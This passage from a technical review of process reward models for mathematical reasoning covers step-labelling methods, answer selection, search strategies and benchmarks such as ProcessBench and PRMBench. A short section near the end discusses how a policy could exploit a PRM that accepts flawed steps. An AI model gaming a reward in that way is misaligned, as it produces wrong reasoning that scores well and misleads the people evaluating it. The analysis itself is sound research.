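A 500-token continuation scores about 0.76 if it starts where the model usually succeeds (c = 0.75) and 0.54 if it starts where the model usually fails (c = 0.25). The algorithm therefore favours short wrong solutions from positions where the model should have succeeded, much as OpenAI had sent its labellers convincing wrong answers. It also adds a bonus for parts of the tree it has rarely visited.

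With up to 100 searches per problem, the method produced 15 million labels using the same amount of computation that exhaustive sampling needed for 200,000. Binary search explains only part of this 75-fold increase, because solutions were divided into about 16 pieces, and binary search cuts the number of rounds for 16 pieces only to four. Much of the increase presumably comes from reusing sampled continuations. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of the labels.

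Most of the reported improvement in the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro model came from voting among many solutions. On the 500 MATH test problems, the model scored 51% with single solutions and 69.4% with a vote among 64 solutions weighted by PRM scores. Plain majority voting among 64 solutions gave 67.2%, so the PRM added 2.2 points, or 11 problems. For the smaller Gemma 2 27B, the PRM raised the result from 54.7% to 58.2%.

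PRMs trained on other data improved Gemini Pro's results less. Gemini Pro scored 67.6% with a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with one trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the latter no better than plain voting. Luo and colleagues also used exhaustive sampling to label solutions from their own Gemini model, and the resulting PRM again gave 67.2%. Training on Gemini's own solutions therefore can't fully explain OmegaPRM's advantage. The number of labels and the choice of which errors to search for may have mattered.

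### What the labels measure

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation under a policy π is the average reward that π will collect from there on. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is simply the probability of success. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025) writes the soft label in these terms, for N continuations from a partial solution s with rewards G₁ to G_N:

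V^π(s) ≈ (G₁ + … + G_N) / N

A model trained on soft labels is therefore a value model, which predicts how often a particular completer will succeed from a given point. A step's label depends on the completer, even though its correctness does not. If a step wrongly states that 18 divided by 6 is 4, a weak completer might never recover from the error, giving the step a label near 0, while a strong one might nearly always recover, giving it a label near 1.

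In the data of Ma and colleagues, a step's value can differ widely from its correctness. One solution begins by proposing to use the Euclidean algorithm to find the greatest common factor of 1001 and 2431. The method is standard and sound, but the step scores only 0.18 because the completer usually went wrong afterwards. In another solution, a line that just announces the final result scores 0.90. Little can go wrong after such a line, so its score depends almost entirely on whether the result is right.

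Monte Carlo labels also miss correct answers reached through bad reasoning, which human step labels were meant to catch. The attempt at the baker problem that subtracts bags from rolls still reaches $15. After its last line, the completer only has to repeat $15, so the nonsensical subtraction gets a label of 1. The labels can spread the result of the answer check over the steps, but they contain no other outside information, so they give no independent reason to prefer reasoning that a person would endorse.

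The original ORM's running score also estimates the value of each partial solution, but the training label for each one comes from a single continuation, the rest of the solution as the model wrote it. Monte Carlo labelling samples N continuations from the same point, which takes more compute but gives a less noisy estimate.

For some purposes, value is more useful than correctness. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that a search should look ahead to the final answer, which a score for the correctness of the steps so far doesn't do. In reinforcement learning, however, value labels become outdated, because the policy changes during training while the labels still describe the old completer. Before PPO improved Mistral-7B, the PRM did better than majority voting on the MATH test problems. Afterward, it chose correct solutions to 41.1%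 of them, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Shao and colleagues suspect that their reward model was too weak for the improved policy, and its outdated labels may have contributed.

The labels are often wrong as judgements of a step's correctness. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found that the completers' labels were 61% to 67% accurate. Larger completers did no better. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached about 66%.

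Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked at where such errors occur in 3,400 human-marked solutions. When a completer rarely solved a problem, its labels tended to place the first mistake too early, because it failed even after correct steps. When a strong completer usually solved the problem, its labels tended to place the mistake too late, because it kept correcting it. Using a stronger completer therefore makes early labels less common but late ones more common. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team have measured the effect on the finished PRMs.

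### Later refinements

Several later methods try to correct for the completer's ability. Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1, so that a sound step on a hard problem is marked down less. Xie and colleagues have a second language model read the successful continuations and count as failures those that explicitly correct the step. In the baker example, this would change the hard label for step 3 from 1 to 0. For one 7-billion-parameter completer, it raised label accuracy from 61% to between 68% and 71%, depending on which model read the continuations.

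*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives each step two separate labels, one for correctness from a language model acting as judge and one for value from sampled continuations.

Other work addresses the number of samples. Ma and colleagues start with six continuations per step and add more only while the estimate remains uncertain. Steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 on average, and those near 0 or 1 received about seven. They report better PRMs, but their scores on MATH500 and GSM8K are weak evidence because they drew their training problems from those benchmarks. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the counts of successes and trials as the training signal, because two successes in eight are much weaker evidence for a success rate of 0.25 than 200 in 800.

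## Choosing answers and guiding search with step scores

To choose an answer with a PRM, a system needs a rule for turning step scores into a decision. The result also has to beat majority voting, or the PRM isn't worth using.

### Combining the scores of one solution

The product rule multiplies the step scores, the minimum rule takes the lowest, and the last-step rule takes the score of the final step. They can rank the same two solutions differently:

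| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A has the higher product and the higher last score, while B has the higher minimum. The rankings differ because of A's doubtful third step. That step's score is A's minimum, but in the product the high scores of the steps around it make up for it. The last-step rule uses only the score for step 4, on the assumption that this score already reflects any doubt about step 3.

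The right rule depends partly on what the labels measured. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. With Monte Carlo labels, which measure value, the last score covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the same risk of error several times. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used a PRM trained on such labels and found that using only the last step's score worked best.

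The product also penalizes length. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, and four steps that each score 0.9 have a product of 0.66, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. Taking the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product for ten steps) removes this effect. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the two rules by deleting a step from one solution in a pool of 32 and scoring it again. The deletion changed the selected solution more often under the product for all seven scorers on both benchmarks, by 9.6 percentage points on average. With a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, the difference was only one or two points, which may be due to chance.

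These choices seldom change whether the final answer is right. With the Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions to 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the product got 372 of the 500 right and the geometric mean 369. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) likewise found only marginal differences between the minimum, average, product and last-step rules. Some other rules are clearly worse. Adding up the scores rewards extra steps, and taking the highest score lets one good step hide an error. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025), accuracy was about five points lower with the sum than with the last-step rule, and about four points lower with the highest score.

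### Choosing among finished solutions

Best-of-N can use these combined scores directly. The main alternative is score-weighted voting, the rule in DeepMind's experiment, which gives each final answer a a total:

S(a) = sum of the scores of all solutions whose answer is a

The answer with the largest total wins. Suppose the policy writes seven solutions to the baker problem, whose correct answer is $15, and a PRM gives them these invented scores:

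| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $15 | 0.7, 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| $12 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Majority voting returns $20, because the policy often makes the same mistake. Best-of-N returns $12, because the PRM scored one bad solution too high. Weighted voting returns $15. It is less affected by a single overrated solution than best-of-N is, and it can avoid a popular wrong answer if the PRM scores that answer low enough. If all the scores are about equal, it gives the same result as majority voting.

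### Searching step by step

Beam search applies the scores before the solutions are complete. In Snell and colleagues' version, with a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the policy writes 16 possible first steps and the PRM scores them. The system keeps the best four and has the policy write four different second steps after each, which makes 16 partial solutions again. It repeats this until the solutions end or it reaches 40 rounds, then takes a score-weighted vote among the finished solutions. The policy writes roughly as much text as it would for 16 independent solutions, but most of it continues from steps that the PRM scored highly.

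Lookahead search is meant to make each score more reliable. Before judging a step, the system has the policy generate up to k further steps, then uses the PRM's score at the end of that continuation. This takes about k + 1 times as much compute.

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on the 500 MATH test problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy and budgets of up to 256 solutions. They first tried a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels. Even best-of-N easily found solutions that this PRM overrated, probably because it was trained on solutions from GPT-4, which differ from PaLM 2's. They therefore switched to Monte Carlo labels on PaLM 2's own solutions.

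With small compute budgets, beam search did much better than weighted best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst with the same budget.

Snell and colleagues then sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the policy solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget increased. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest, no method made much progress, since a search can only choose among steps the policy can generate.

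Picking the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per problem. The researchers suggest that a deployed system could share some of this work with the search, but they did not test this.

The general finding has held up on newer models. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared well-known strategies on eight open models and found no strategy that was best in every case. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best strategy also depends heavily on which PRM is used.

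### Why a harder search finds more of the scorer's mistakes

In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search produced some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content and others that were only one or two steps long. The PRM still gave them high scores, so the search selected them.

Cobbe and colleagues had suspected the same problem when their verifier chose from very large pools, and it can grow quickly with the size of the pool. Suppose a PRM scores one in every 100 wrong solutions above any correct one. The chance that a pool contains at least one such solution is 4% with four wrong solutions, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256, although the PRM's average accuracy is the same in each case. Real PRMs can be much less accurate than this when judging individual steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a baseline PRM accepted 69.3% of the wrong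 steps in one benchmark, and that the paper's own training method reduced this to 47.1%.

Beam search repeats the selection at every step, so it spends more compute on an overrated step, and all the continuations of that step inherit the error. The risk of losing good partial solutions also grows with each step. If a PRM's scores have a 5% chance at each step of making the search drop every partial solution that could still succeed, 40% of ten-step searches will fail for that reason alone.

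Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this loss with two 7-billion-parameter policies. They compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. When each method produced a single solution, PRM-guided beam search covered more problems than plain sampling. When each produced 32, beam search's coverage was about 5 points lower than sampling's on GSM8K and nearly 30 points lower on MATH. Beam search also had a larger compute budget, because it considered eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

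To find the cause, the researchers took failed searches guided by a value model and sampled continuations from their partial solutions. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the policy had generated a step that could still lead to the right answer, but the value model had ranked it too low for the search to keep. Coverage overstates the practical advantage of plain sampling, however, because a user who wants one answer still needs a way to pick it from the 32.

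### Against majority voting in mathematics

Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer a system returns. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a Qwen PRM of the same size on 23 sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Text generated, relative to voting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting among 8 solutions | 71.4 | 1 |
| Best of 8, last-step rule | 72.7 | 1 |
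| Beam search | 71.9 | 2.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 10.9 |
| At least one of the 8 is correct | 79.8 | 1 |

Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising branches to a full solution and passes the resulting scores back up the tree, used eleven times as much text as voting without improving mean accuracy. Much of its low mean comes from one test set, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Even so, neither kind of search did better than scoring eight finished solutions and picking the best.

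The PRM's 1.3-point advantage over voting is statistically significant but much smaller than the lead of almost nine points that Lightman and colleagues found with 1,860 solutions per problem. The comparison also slightly favours the PRM because it leaves out the computation needed for scoring. A 7-billion-parameter scorer uses about as much arithmetic to read a solution as a policy of the same size uses to write it, although reading is much faster because the scorer can process all the tokens at once. For the same arithmetic, majority voting could therefore have used about 16 solutions instead of eight.

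The last row of the table shows how much a better PRM could improve accuracy. In about 7% of cases, the policy had written a correct answer but best-of-8 returned a wrong one. The PRM's scores were also less informative early in a solution, when search relies on them most. Their correlation with final-answer correctness was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier.

### In law, medicine and other subjects

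Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of step scores carries over to other subjects. They trained four kinds of scorer from the same base models: an ORM and a PRM that output a number directly, and generative versions of both, which write out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The direct PRM beat the direct ORM, and the smaller version of the direct ORM did worse than majority voting. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the direct PRM was no better than the direct ORM, and the generative PRM did worst. The generative ORM was the best overall and improved results in every subject.

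Lee and colleagues give two main explanations. The first is label quality. People had marked the steps in the mathematics data, but a language model marked those in the other subjects, and the direct PRM was very sensitive when the researchers deliberately added errors to its labels. The second is solution length. Under the minimum rule, a PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of good steps will reject 8% of sound four-step solutions but 55% of sound 40-step solutions. Policies tended to write longer solutions on MMLU-Pro, and some of these recovered from an early mistake. A PRM trained to stop at the first error can miss such a recovery.

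The evidence that length matters is stronger for the generative PRM, which gained less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61). For the direct PRM the correlation was only −0.06, so bad labels may be the more likely cause there. *ContextPRM* (2025) also suggests that the training signal matters. It trained a PRM to judge whether each step follows coherently from the context, instead of whether the step is correct in isolation, and reports consistent gains outside mathematics.

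The generative ORM performed well, but it took 0.057 seconds to score a solution, more than 100 times as long as either direct model, because it wrote ten separate checks. Comparing it with majority voting on the same number of solutions ignores this extra computation, which majority voting could have used to generate more solutions.

### When the policy already checks its own work

Reasoning models often check and correct their work before they answer, which leaves a PRM fewer errors to catch. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports that using existing PRMs to rerank solutions from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, gave little or no benefit and often did worse than majority voting.

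*PRISM* (2026) tests a more elaborate use of step scores with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The method scores ten initial solutions and weights them accordingly. If a few have nearly all the weight, it copies those and drops weaker ones. The model then proposes a revision of each solution. The system always accepts revisions that raise the score and sometimes accepts ones that lower it, to avoid settling too early. A revision that halves the score has a 42% chance of being accepted. After five rounds, the system takes a score-weighted vote. The scorer is gpt-oss-20b itself, prompted to check the steps, rather than a separately trained PRM.

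The table gives accuracy on two mathematics competitions and on 120 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with the estimated cost of running all three.

| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting among 10 solutions | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Score-weighted voting among 10 solutions | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
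| Recursive Self-Aggregation, then majority voting | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| PRISM, then majority voting | 87.8 | 72.2 | 71.7 | $6.76 |
| PRISM, then score-weighted voting | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |

The methods in the first two rows used similar amounts of compute, and the step scores made almost no difference there. The full method was far more accurate, but it used nearly eight times as much compute as majority voting, enough to generate almost 80 solutions instead of ten. The step scores also don't explain the whole gain. Recursive Self-Aggregation, which has the model repeatedly combine several solutions into new ones without any PRM, did better than PRISM on HMMT and slightly worse on the other two tests, with 60% of the compute.

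A scorer stronger than the policy can help more. PRISM improved further when a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the solutions and one with 14 or 30 billion scored them. But a developer who has the larger model could also ask it to solve the problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, recommends doing that when selection does no better than the verifier alone. It found verification justified only where voting left room for improvement and the verifier was both clearly stronger than the policy and from a different model family.

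Majority voting also needs answers that software can match and count. Two correct programs or proofs rarely have the same text, so voting is of little use there and a score for each candidate is more valuable. On two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, PRISM solved 80.3% and 72.8% of the problems, compared with 74.2% and 71.1% for Recursive Self-Aggregation. Where a developer can run tests on the code, however, the test results may be much more reliable than a model's step scores.

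## What Qwen found about labels and evaluation

In January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek's sceptical account, Alibaba's Qwen team described its own attempts to build a PRM in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team's first PRMs, trained on Monte Carlo labels, chose answers no better than majority voting. The team found problems with both the labels and the usual way of testing PRMs, then trained two PRMs that did much better.

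### A large dataset and a weak PRM

Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 mathematics questions with known answers. Qwen's own mathematics models wrote six to eight solutions to each, and a Qwen model then sampled eight continuations from each step. The team trained three PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The first was trained on hard labels, which mark a step correct if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. The second was trained on soft labels, which record the share of continuations that reach it. The third, for comparison, was trained on PRM800K, OpenAI's human-labelled dataset.

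Each PRM chose among eight solutions to every problem in seven benchmarks, using the product of the step scores. Majority voting averaged 66.2% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the PRM trained on hard labels, 64.9% for the one trained on human labels and 64.4% for the one trained on soft labels. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 74.7% of the problems, so a PRM could have beaten voting by up to 8.5 points.

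The product rule may account for some of the shortfall. When Zhang and colleagues later compared scoring rules, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did better using only the last step's score. One they trained on the Math-Shepherd data rose from 64.3% to 65.4%, still below majority voting.

### How ProcessBench tests a PRM

Choosing answers is an indirect test of whether a PRM can judge steps. A month earlier, the Qwen team had released a direct test, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. A model must identify that step or conclude that the whole solution is correct.

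The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Because these models divide their text differently, Zheng and colleagues had another model move the paragraph breaks to make each step a complete piece of reasoning.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. They looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing conditions or justifications. Three annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more until three gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions overall. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept and labelled as wrong, the first three annotators all agreed only 48% of the time.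 The filtering should make the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the solutions hardest to judge.

Each of the four parts has its own score. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it is low if either one is low. A model that accepts every solution has zero accuracy on the flawed ones and scores zero. A model that places the baker solution's error at step 4 instead of step 3 gets no credit for that solution. On the GSM8K part, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the first error in 53.1% of the flawed solutions and accepted 95.3% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 68.2. The overall score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the four parts.

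Zheng and colleagues found that the open PRMs available in late 2024 averaged between 26.6 and 42.1, and none reached 25 on either Olympiad-level part. GPT-4o, a general model prompted to check the steps, scored 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. The two PRMs from Qwen's failed first attempt each scored 40.2, below the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels.

### Three sources of labels

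Zhang and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with labels from people and from an LLM judge to see how much the labels mattered. They prompted the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check each step. It wrote an analysis of each paragraph and stopped at the first error.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
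| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The comparison between the judge's labels and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels is the cleanest because both used the same questions and solutions. The judge's advantage comes from harder problems. Its labels produced the PRM with the higher F1 on OlympiadBench (39.4 against 19.4) and Omni-MATH (36.1 against 19.8), but the Monte Carlo labels produced the better PRM on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9).

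Human labels gave the best result with the fewest samples. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, yet the PRM trained on it also led on both Olympiad-level parts. But PRM800K's questions and solutions differ from Qwen's, so label quality may not explain the whole lead.

The accuracies behind the F1 scores suggest how Monte Carlo labels fail on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. The completer's failures after correct steps probably taught the first PRM to reject good reasoning. That PRM also found the first error in only 12% of the flawed solutions. By contrast, the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of the correct solutions but found the first error in just 4% of the flawed ones.

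### Why better error-finders chose worse answers

The ranking reversed in the best-of-8 test of Qwen's Monte Carlo labels, the judge's labels and the human labels. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, since only one percentage point separates first from last and all three scored below majority voting. About two thirds of the gap between the Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. But Zhang and colleagues found reasons to expect best-of-N to favour a PRM that overlooks errors.

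One reason is that policies often reach the right answer through a wrong step. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, 18.8% of those from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues later checked a sample of correct answers from their own 7-billion-parameter policy by hand and also found more such errors on harder problems.

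Best-of-N counts a solution as a success if its final answer is correct, even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose the policy writes two solutions to the baker problem. One subtracts bags from rolls and reaches the right answer, $15, by luck. The other makes a subtle mistake and reaches $12. A PRM that catches only the nonsensical subtraction will select the $12 solution and be marked wrong, while a PRM that misses both errors may select the $15 solution and be marked right.

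Most PRMs missed wrong steps in solutions that reached the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM identified the wrong step in the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. With every solution weighted equally, the original Math-Shepherd PRM identified it in about 14% of them and the PRM trained on PRM800K in about 33%. Qwen's two finished PRMs reached about 56% and 66%.

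Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step each PRM scored lowest. That score matters most when solutions are selected by the product or minimum rule. For four open PRMs, including the Math-Shepherd one, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the figure for an eight-step solution would be 12.5%. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were partly working as ORMs. The proportion was much lower for Qwen's finished PRMs.

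Zhang and colleagues attribute this drift from process to outcome to developers optimizing their PRMs for best-of-N. That is plausible, but they did not train the same PRM with and without such optimization. Monte Carlo labels could produce the same pattern, because success is easiest to predict once the answer has been written. At least three of the four PRMs learned from labels derived from final answers.

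### PRMBench as a second check

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests PRMs on correct solutions from PRM800K, most of which GPT-4o rewrote to contain particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

The cases fall into nine categories. Some solutions contain redundant or circular steps. Others contradict known facts or an earlier step, apply a theory where it doesn't hold, or state something false with great confidence. Some omit a necessary condition or include a subtly altered statement as a trap. The ninth category contains several correct solutions to the same problem, all of which a PRM should accept. The overall score combines one F1 score for recognizing correct steps with another for recognizing wrong ones, and random guessing gets 50.

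| Scorer | Overall | Redundant or circular steps | Factual and logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| o1-mini as judge (394 cases) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 68.2 | 54.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 66.8 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 65.5 | 52.1 | 71.0 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.0 | 47.1 | 45.7 |

PRMBench confirms that Qwen's PRMs are much better at finding errors than the Math-Shepherd PRM, but it does not reproduce the large lead o1-mini had on ProcessBench. Qwen's 72B PRM did slightly better than o1-mini on factual and logical errors and fell behind mainly on redundant and circular steps. Training for correctness does little to teach a PRM to penalize redundancy, since a redundant step can be true. The low overall scores are therefore partly due to testing these PRMs on a task they were not trained to do.

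Song and colleagues also compared the PRMBench scores of seven PRMs with how well they chose among eight solutions. Somers' D, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.05, so a better PRMBench score did not predict better selection. The Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 74.3% at selection and Qwen's 7B PRM 73.4%.

With only seven PRMs, this is a rough estimate. All seven also scored within 2.4 points of one another at selection, which leaves little variation for another score to predict. The result is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that best-of-8 scores can hide large differences in how well PRMs judge steps.

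### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem by labeling the data with both the judge and Monte Carlo sampling. They kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on where the first error was, a procedure they call consensus filtering.

In the failed baker solution, two of the eight continuations reached the right answer despite the wrong division in step 3, so the hard label for that step is "correct". A competent judge would mark step 3 as the first error. The two methods disagree, so the filter discards the solution.

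About 40% of the 860,000 samples passed the filter. A PRM trained on this smaller set did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three PRMs' best-of-8 results barely differed. Filtering reduced the training data but not the labelling work, because every solution needed both kinds of label before the team could discard any. The filter may also leave too few examples of errors that a completer can easily correct, such as the wrong division.

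The team also used the filter to revisit the choice between hard and soft labels. On three million unfiltered samples, the two gave similar results. After filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better on both best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, and that soft labels blur this by giving many correct steps a value below 1.

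Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels worked better for classifying steps. The filter may explain the difference. In unfiltered data, a soft label can show that a step with one lucky continuation is doubtful. Once a judge has confirmed where the error is, the soft label adds less information, and the completer's failures after correct steps add noise.

Zhang and colleagues then used the unfiltered three million samples to vary the share of a step's eight continuations that had to succeed for the step to count as correct. Results on both tests got worse as this threshold rose from 1/8 to 7/8, so the best rule was to mark a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. This may be because high thresholds mislabel correct steps. If a completer succeeds half the time after a correct step, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 99.6% of the time, but seven or more will succeed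 only 3.5% of the time. A 7/8 threshold would therefore label nearly all such steps as errors.

The finished PRMs used hard labels and consensus filtering. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, up from 40.2 in the first attempt. It also beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks in the best-of-8 test, with an average of 67.6%. Some of the gain on ProcessBench may come from familiarity with Qwen's writing style, since Qwen models wrote all the solutions in the training data and about two thirds of those in ProcessBench.

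### The 72B PRM against the 72B ORM

Qwen already had a 72-billion-parameter ORM, so Zhang and colleagues could compare it with a PRM of the same size. The first three rows of the table give accuracy in choosing answers, and the last gives the F1 score for finding errors.

| Test | Majority voting | 72B ORM | 72B PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, 7B policy | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Best of 8, 72B policy | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
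| Best of 64, 7B policy, six benchmarks | 56.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| ProcessBench | | 38.9 | 78.3 |

The two models were about equally good at choosing answers. The ORM's lead in the best-of-64 test comes from one competition, AIME 2024, where it chose correctly on four more of the 30 problems. Without that competition, the PRM would have led by about one point. Zhang and colleagues also tried the PRM in a search that generated eight candidates for each step and kept the best. With a different 7-billion-parameter policy, this search averaged 66.6%, while the ORM averaged 66.5% by choosing among eight finished solutions.

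The PRM was far better at finding errors, but the test did not suit the ORM, which was trained to score complete solutions. The researchers had to give it each partial solution as a separate case. Even so, the ORM scored 38.9, higher than the Math-Shepherd PRM's 31.5. Uesato and colleagues had similarly found that an ORM can learn something about steps without step labels.

These results give a developer who only wants correct final answers little reason to pay for step labels. The case for a PRM is stronger when someone needs to know where a solution went wrong, but general models can also be used as judges for this. On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored 87.9, almost ten points higher than Qwen's larger PRM, though it is slower because it writes out its checks.

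A model can judge steps well without being good at choosing answers. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Qwen, scored 71.5 on ProcessBench. When Zhang and colleagues used it to pick, from eight solutions, the one with the highest share of correct steps, it averaged 65.3%, slightly below majority voting. It reached 67.6%, level with the 7B PRM, when it compared the solutions in pairs in a knockout tournament.

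The size of the PRM relative to the policy also affected the results. When the 7B PRM chose among solutions from a 72B policy, it averaged 69.9%, slightly below majority voting.

### Outcome drift and reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues describe drift in the PRM, which is different from reward hacking by the policy. They report no reinforcement-learning runs, so their study contains no direct evidence that a policy exploited a PRM during training. In their limitations section, they describe the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning as unexplored.

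Song and colleagues do raise the possibility of reward hacking, because the PRMs they tested often accepted flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. But they too only scored existing solutions. Both studies identify a weakness that training could exploit, since a PRM that accepts flawed steps would reward a policy for writing more of them. Zheng and colleagues make the same criticism of outcome rewards, based on how often ProcessBench solutions with correct answers contain errors.

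### ProcessBench results since 2025

Later PRMs have come close to Qwen's results, mostly with smaller models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a PRM that reads the whole solution, including the steps after the one it is judging, and writes an analysis before each verdict. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and the 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3. The paper's comparison leaves out Qwen's finished PRMs, which scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The larger GPRM model comes within three points of Qwen's larger model with about a fifth of the parameters.

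GPRM scored 74.6 on PRMBench, higher than any model Song and colleagues tested. Some of its training examples came from PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions. This overlap can't explain much of the result, because the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before the training stage that used those examples and gained only one point from it.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that Qwen's PRM had the best overall ProcessBench result in its comparison, which it attributes to the PRM's large amount of step-level training data. Other work looks for labels that take less effort to produce. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports better results than Monte Carlo labels on all four parts of ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM, trained without step labels,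 that beat its LLM-judge baseline by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

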